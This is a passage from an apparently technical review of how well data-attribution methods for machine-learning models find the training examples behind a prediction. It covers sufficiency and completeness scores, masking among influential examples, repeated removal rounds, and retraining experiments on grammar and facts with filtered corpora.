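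Gu and colleagues call a list of training examples "sufficient" if a model trained on only those examples makes the same prediction as a model trained on all the data. They tested this on SST-2, a dataset of 67,349 short movie-review texts with positive or negative labels, by fine-tuning models on each method's top 100 examples. These models gave the same label as a model trained on all the data for 98.6 to 99.8 percent of test examples, compared with 28 percent for models trained on 100 random examples. So 100 examples can be enough to reproduce a prediction, but the list may omit thousands of others that also influenced it.

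A reverse test can also fail because the chosen examples are unevenly spread across classes. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* reports that classifiers trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images reached 15.7 percent accuracy when the images were chosen with TRAK and 30.8 percent when they were chosen at random. Class imbalance caused much of the shortfall.

The reverse test suits fine-tuning better than pretraining, since a model trained on only 1,000 documents would barely learn English. For pretraining, an auditor could instead remove the top results of every available method from the corpus, then add back one method's results, retrain, and see whether the behaviour returns. Nobody appears to have tried measuring recall this way.

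### IAEval's completeness score

Gu and colleagues also required attribution methods to be complete. They call a set of examples complete if it contains every training example that can support the prediction, so that the remaining data can't support it. This is close to requiring 100 percent recall. Removing the set and retraining would be the natural way to check it, but their score, C%, uses a different procedure.

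They rank all the training examples for a query and divide the ranking into *N* equal pieces. They take the top ten examples of the whole ranking and the last ten of each piece, which gives *N* + 1 small subsets. They train a model on each subset and record *S*ᵤ, the percentage of test examples for which the model trained on subset *u* agrees with the model trained on all the data. Then

$$C\% = \max_{1 \leq n \leq N}\left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} S_u \;-\; \frac{1}{N+1-n}\sum_{v=n+1}^{N+1} S_v\right\}$$

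The formula splits the ranking in two at every possible place and takes the largest difference in average agreement between the upper and lower parts. Suppose *N* is 4 and the agreement falls from 100 to 95, 60, 10 and 5 percent. Splitting after the third subset gives the largest difference, so C% is 85 − 7.5 = 77.5.

On SST-2, similarity of internal features scored 91.7, gradient similarity 87.7, and representer point selection 69.5. Representer point selection multiplies feature similarity by a gradient that is large for training examples the model fits badly, so a few of those examples can rank near the top for every query.

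C% measures how cleanly a ranking separates examples that lead to the prediction from examples that don't. It doesn't measure recall, because its formula doesn't count the influential examples a method finds or misses. In the invented case above, the best cut falls in the third quarter of the ranking. On SST-2, that would put more than 33,000 examples above the cut, too many to serve as an explanation. A method could also probably score close to 100 by ranking every positive text above every negative one for a positive query, and the reverse for a negative query. Training on ten positive examples would teach the model to answer "positive", and training on ten negative ones would teach it to answer "negative", regardless of which examples had influenced the prediction.

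The score can also miss weak influence. Ten low-ranked examples may not produce a prediction that 30,000 would produce together. Moving an influential example from rank 50 to rank 5,000 also does not change the score unless the example enters or leaves one of the subsets.

### Examples that mask one another

Even with exact scores, the examples with the largest individual effects may not form the group whose removal has the largest effect. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) studied this problem in *Finding Most Influential Sets* for simple regressions, where they could find that group exactly.

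A line through the origin is fitted to four data points: A (1, 4), B (2, 3), C (2, 3) and D (1, −4). B and C are copies. An auditor wants to find the two points whose removal lowers the slope most.

| Points removed | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| A | 0.89 |
| B | 1.00 |
| A and B | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0 |

A greedy search removes the point with the largest effect, recalculates the effects, and repeats. Here it removes A and then B (or C), which leaves a slope of 0.40. Removing B and C would bring the slope to zero, but the search doesn't start with either because each copy masks the other's effect. It never puts A back, so it can't reach the best pair.

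Konrad and Kuschnig show that removing a group *G* lowers the slope by

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in G} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin G} x_i^2}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the vertical distance of point *i* above the original line. Removing a point changes the numerator and also shrinks the denominator, which amplifies the effect of every other point in the group. Their algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible effect, gives each point a score of *x*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + η*x*ᵢ², and selects the *k* highest. It then uses that group's actual effect as the new η and repeats until the group stops changing. In the example, η = 0 selects A and one copy, with an effect of 0.8. With η = 0.8, the copies score 4.4 each and A scores 3.6, so the algorithm switches to B and C, the best pair.

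The algorithm took less than 200 milliseconds to choose 100,000 of a million points. Trying every group of 10 among only 100 points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. However, the algorithm works only when the effect has this kind of ratio form, which a neural network's output generally doesn't.

In a trial of microcredit in Mongolia, Konrad and Kuschnig looked for the households whose removal would most reduce the estimated benefit. A greedy search made a choice that it couldn't undo, and its results fell further behind the best ones as the groups grew. In most of their other datasets, the greedy search found groups with nearly the largest possible effect, but their members often differed from those of the best groups. A large removal effect therefore doesn't prove that a list contains the right examples.

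Some attribution methods for neural networks also rescore the remaining examples after each choice, without retraining. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* does this by subtracting the part of the query's gradient that the chosen examples already explain. This helps a list cover different sources, but it can push near-copies down the ranking, and a developer deleting poisoned data needs to find those copies.

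### Repeated rounds of removal

An auditor can look for masked documents by repeating the process. After removing the first list, they retrain, run the attribution method on the new model, remove the new top documents as well, and continue until the behaviour is gone. No published study appears to have measured recall this way, and the numbers below are invented.

| Round | Documents removed so far | Answer's probability | After removing as many random documents |
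|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Removing the second and third lists lowered the probability by much more than removing the first, so the original list of 1,000 missed a lot. Removing the same documents in another order would divide the fall differently, so the first list's share of the total fall, 0.15 out of 0.55, is not its recall. To estimate recall, the auditor would judge the documents from every round and treat them as a pool. The estimate would be an upper limit, as with any pool.

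Repeated rounds work for documents that can replace one another, but not for documents the model needs together. In the founder example, removing the document that names the founder ends the behaviour in the first round, so the auditor stops before finding the one about the birthplace, an omission the reverse test would reveal.

### Influential sentences outside a filter

Dai and colleagues ran the largest of these removal experiments on language models. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.44 million Wikipedia sentences, changing only the initial parameters from one to the next. They tested 15 grammatical patterns by checking whether each model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

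For each pattern, Dai and colleagues used hand-written rules to find the sentences that contain it, and they call these sentences direct evidence. They scored the whole corpus with EK-FAC, set the direct evidence aside, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the other sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. Each new model started from the same parameters as the original and was trained on the remaining data in the same order.

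For every pattern and model, removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing matched random ones. Averaged over the five models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. For the five patterns with enough direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 random sentences that matched the filter. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Pattern | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Influential non-matching sentences removed | Matching sentences removed |
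|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| Regular and irregular plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 92.3 |
| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 71.3 |

The comparison between the last two columns isn't quite fair, because one group contains the highest-scoring sentences of its kind and the other was chosen at random. The random group contained only 13 percent of the direct evidence for agreement across a prepositional phrase, but 87 percent for agreement across a relative clause, where removing it still did less damage than removing the highest-scoring group.

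Direct evidence made up at most 34.1 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any pattern. That maximum was for agreement across a prepositional phrase, where the filter matches 18.3 percent of the corpus, or about 447,000 sentences. If an auditor treated those 447,000 as the full set of influential sentences, EK-FAC's top 60,000 would have a precision of 34 percent and a recall of about 5 percent. This calculation counts the non-matching sentences in the top 60,000 as mistakes, but they clearly mattered as a group.

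The share of direct evidence also depends on how far down the ranking one looks. For quantifiers after "there" ("There aren't many lights"), direct evidence made up 90 percent of the top 100 sentences but 15 percent of the top 60,000. An auditor who checked only the first hundred results would conclude that nearly all the influential sentences contain the pattern.

Some of the "indirect" evidence would count as direct by ordinary standards. For example, one filter matches words such as "those" only before nouns on a fixed list, so it misses "those products" because "products" isn't on the list. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how often the filters missed examples of a pattern.

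Most of the largest losses were on patterns the models had barely learned. For sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55 to 6 percent. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent, so the retrained models had learned to prefer the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues say that in such cases the removal may only have shifted preferences tied to the test's sentence templates. On the seven patterns where the original models scored above 85 percent, the median extra loss was about 8 points, and accuracy never fell below 78 percent.

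Those patterns may have survived because all the direct evidence was still in the corpus. In an earlier study, Patil and colleagues removed the direct evidence and left the rest, and the models still learned most patterns fairly well. If the two kinds of evidence can replace each other, we would need to remove both at once to measure how much the model depends on them together, which neither experiment did.

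The 60,000 sentences probably didn't include every influential one either. For agreement between words such as "this" and the noun that follows, removing the top 20,000 lowered performance by 5.4 points more than random removal did, and removing the top 60,000 lowered it by 8.6 points more. So sentences well past rank 20,000 still had influence, and the experiment doesn't show where that influence ended. Testing larger removals would take a lot of compute. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, while computing the influence scores took 190 on less powerful GPUs.

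### Removing everything a filter matches

In the experiments described earlier, Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed all the text that their filters matched. Their models were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They measured precision only on queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The table shows the precision of K-FAC, the best of their three influence methods on grammar, for their largest models.

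| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Queries that depended on the filtered text | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98% | 91% | 69 of 1,000 | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86% | 54% | 33 of 100 | 51% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 59% | 45% | 191 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75% | 50% | 354 of 1,000 | 30% |

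Precision was highest for the pattern that depended least on the filtered text. The 86 percent for quantifiers after "there" comes from only 69 queries, because the filtered model still got most of the other queries right. BM25 reached 100 percent on sentences with reflexives, while K-FAC reached 30 percent. For facts, no influence method exceeded 35 percent on one corpus or 26 percent on the other.

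Few facts depended on the filtered text. The model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, had learned 113 of the 601 facts that its corpus supported, and filtering removed 52 of them. The Wikipedia model lost 261 of 659. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because the filtered models also got 30 and 158 facts right that the full models had got wrong. These gains could come from the removal of competing answers, as in the earlier Warsaw example. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, in a different data order, and had no control with random sentences removed, so chance could also explain them. If the gains were pure chance, about as many losses would be too, and filtering would account for only about 22 of the 52 losses and 103 of the 261.

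The filters were also imperfect. Sindlinger and colleagues checked two of them by hand on 100 candidate sentences each. The filter for quantifiers after "there" had a precision of 93 percent and a recall of 78 percent, and the filter for "which" questions scored 62 percent on both. These errors limit the score of even a perfect attribution method. A method that returned exactly the sentences containing the pattern would have a measured recall equal to the filter's precision and a measured precision equal to the filter's recall, so it would score only 62 percent on both for "which" questions.

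The sentences a filter misses matter more in a larger corpus. The largest corpus was about 82 times the size of the smallest, which had 68 million tokens. If the filter missed 22 percent of the sentences with quantifiers after "there", the filtered large corpus still contained about 18 times as many of them as the whole small one. The model trained on the small corpus scored 92 percent on this pattern, so it isn't surprising that the model trained on the filtered large corpus scored 91. Many of the missed sentences were garbled, however, and the model may have learned less from them.

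### Using a filter's matches as the answer set

Both studies suggest that a filter's matches are a poor substitute for the set of influential examples. The filter includes sentences the model doesn't need and misses influential sentences that lack the pattern. In Yu and colleagues' test on real facts, removing the marked supporting examples similarly reduced accuracy less than removing the examples chosen by the better gradient methods.

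An auditor can still use a filter to measure how many supporting examples a method finds, after checking the filter's precision and recall on a sample. To measure influence, the auditor should first remove the matching text and retrain with several seeds, alongside a matched random control. The auditor should then keep only the queries that consistently fail without the matching text. Even for those queries, the matching text may be only part of what the model needed.

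High-ranking examples that the filter doesn't match should count as unjudged, not as wrong. For all five patterns where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, removing high-ranking sentences that the filter didn't match did more damage than removing the same number of sentences that it did match.
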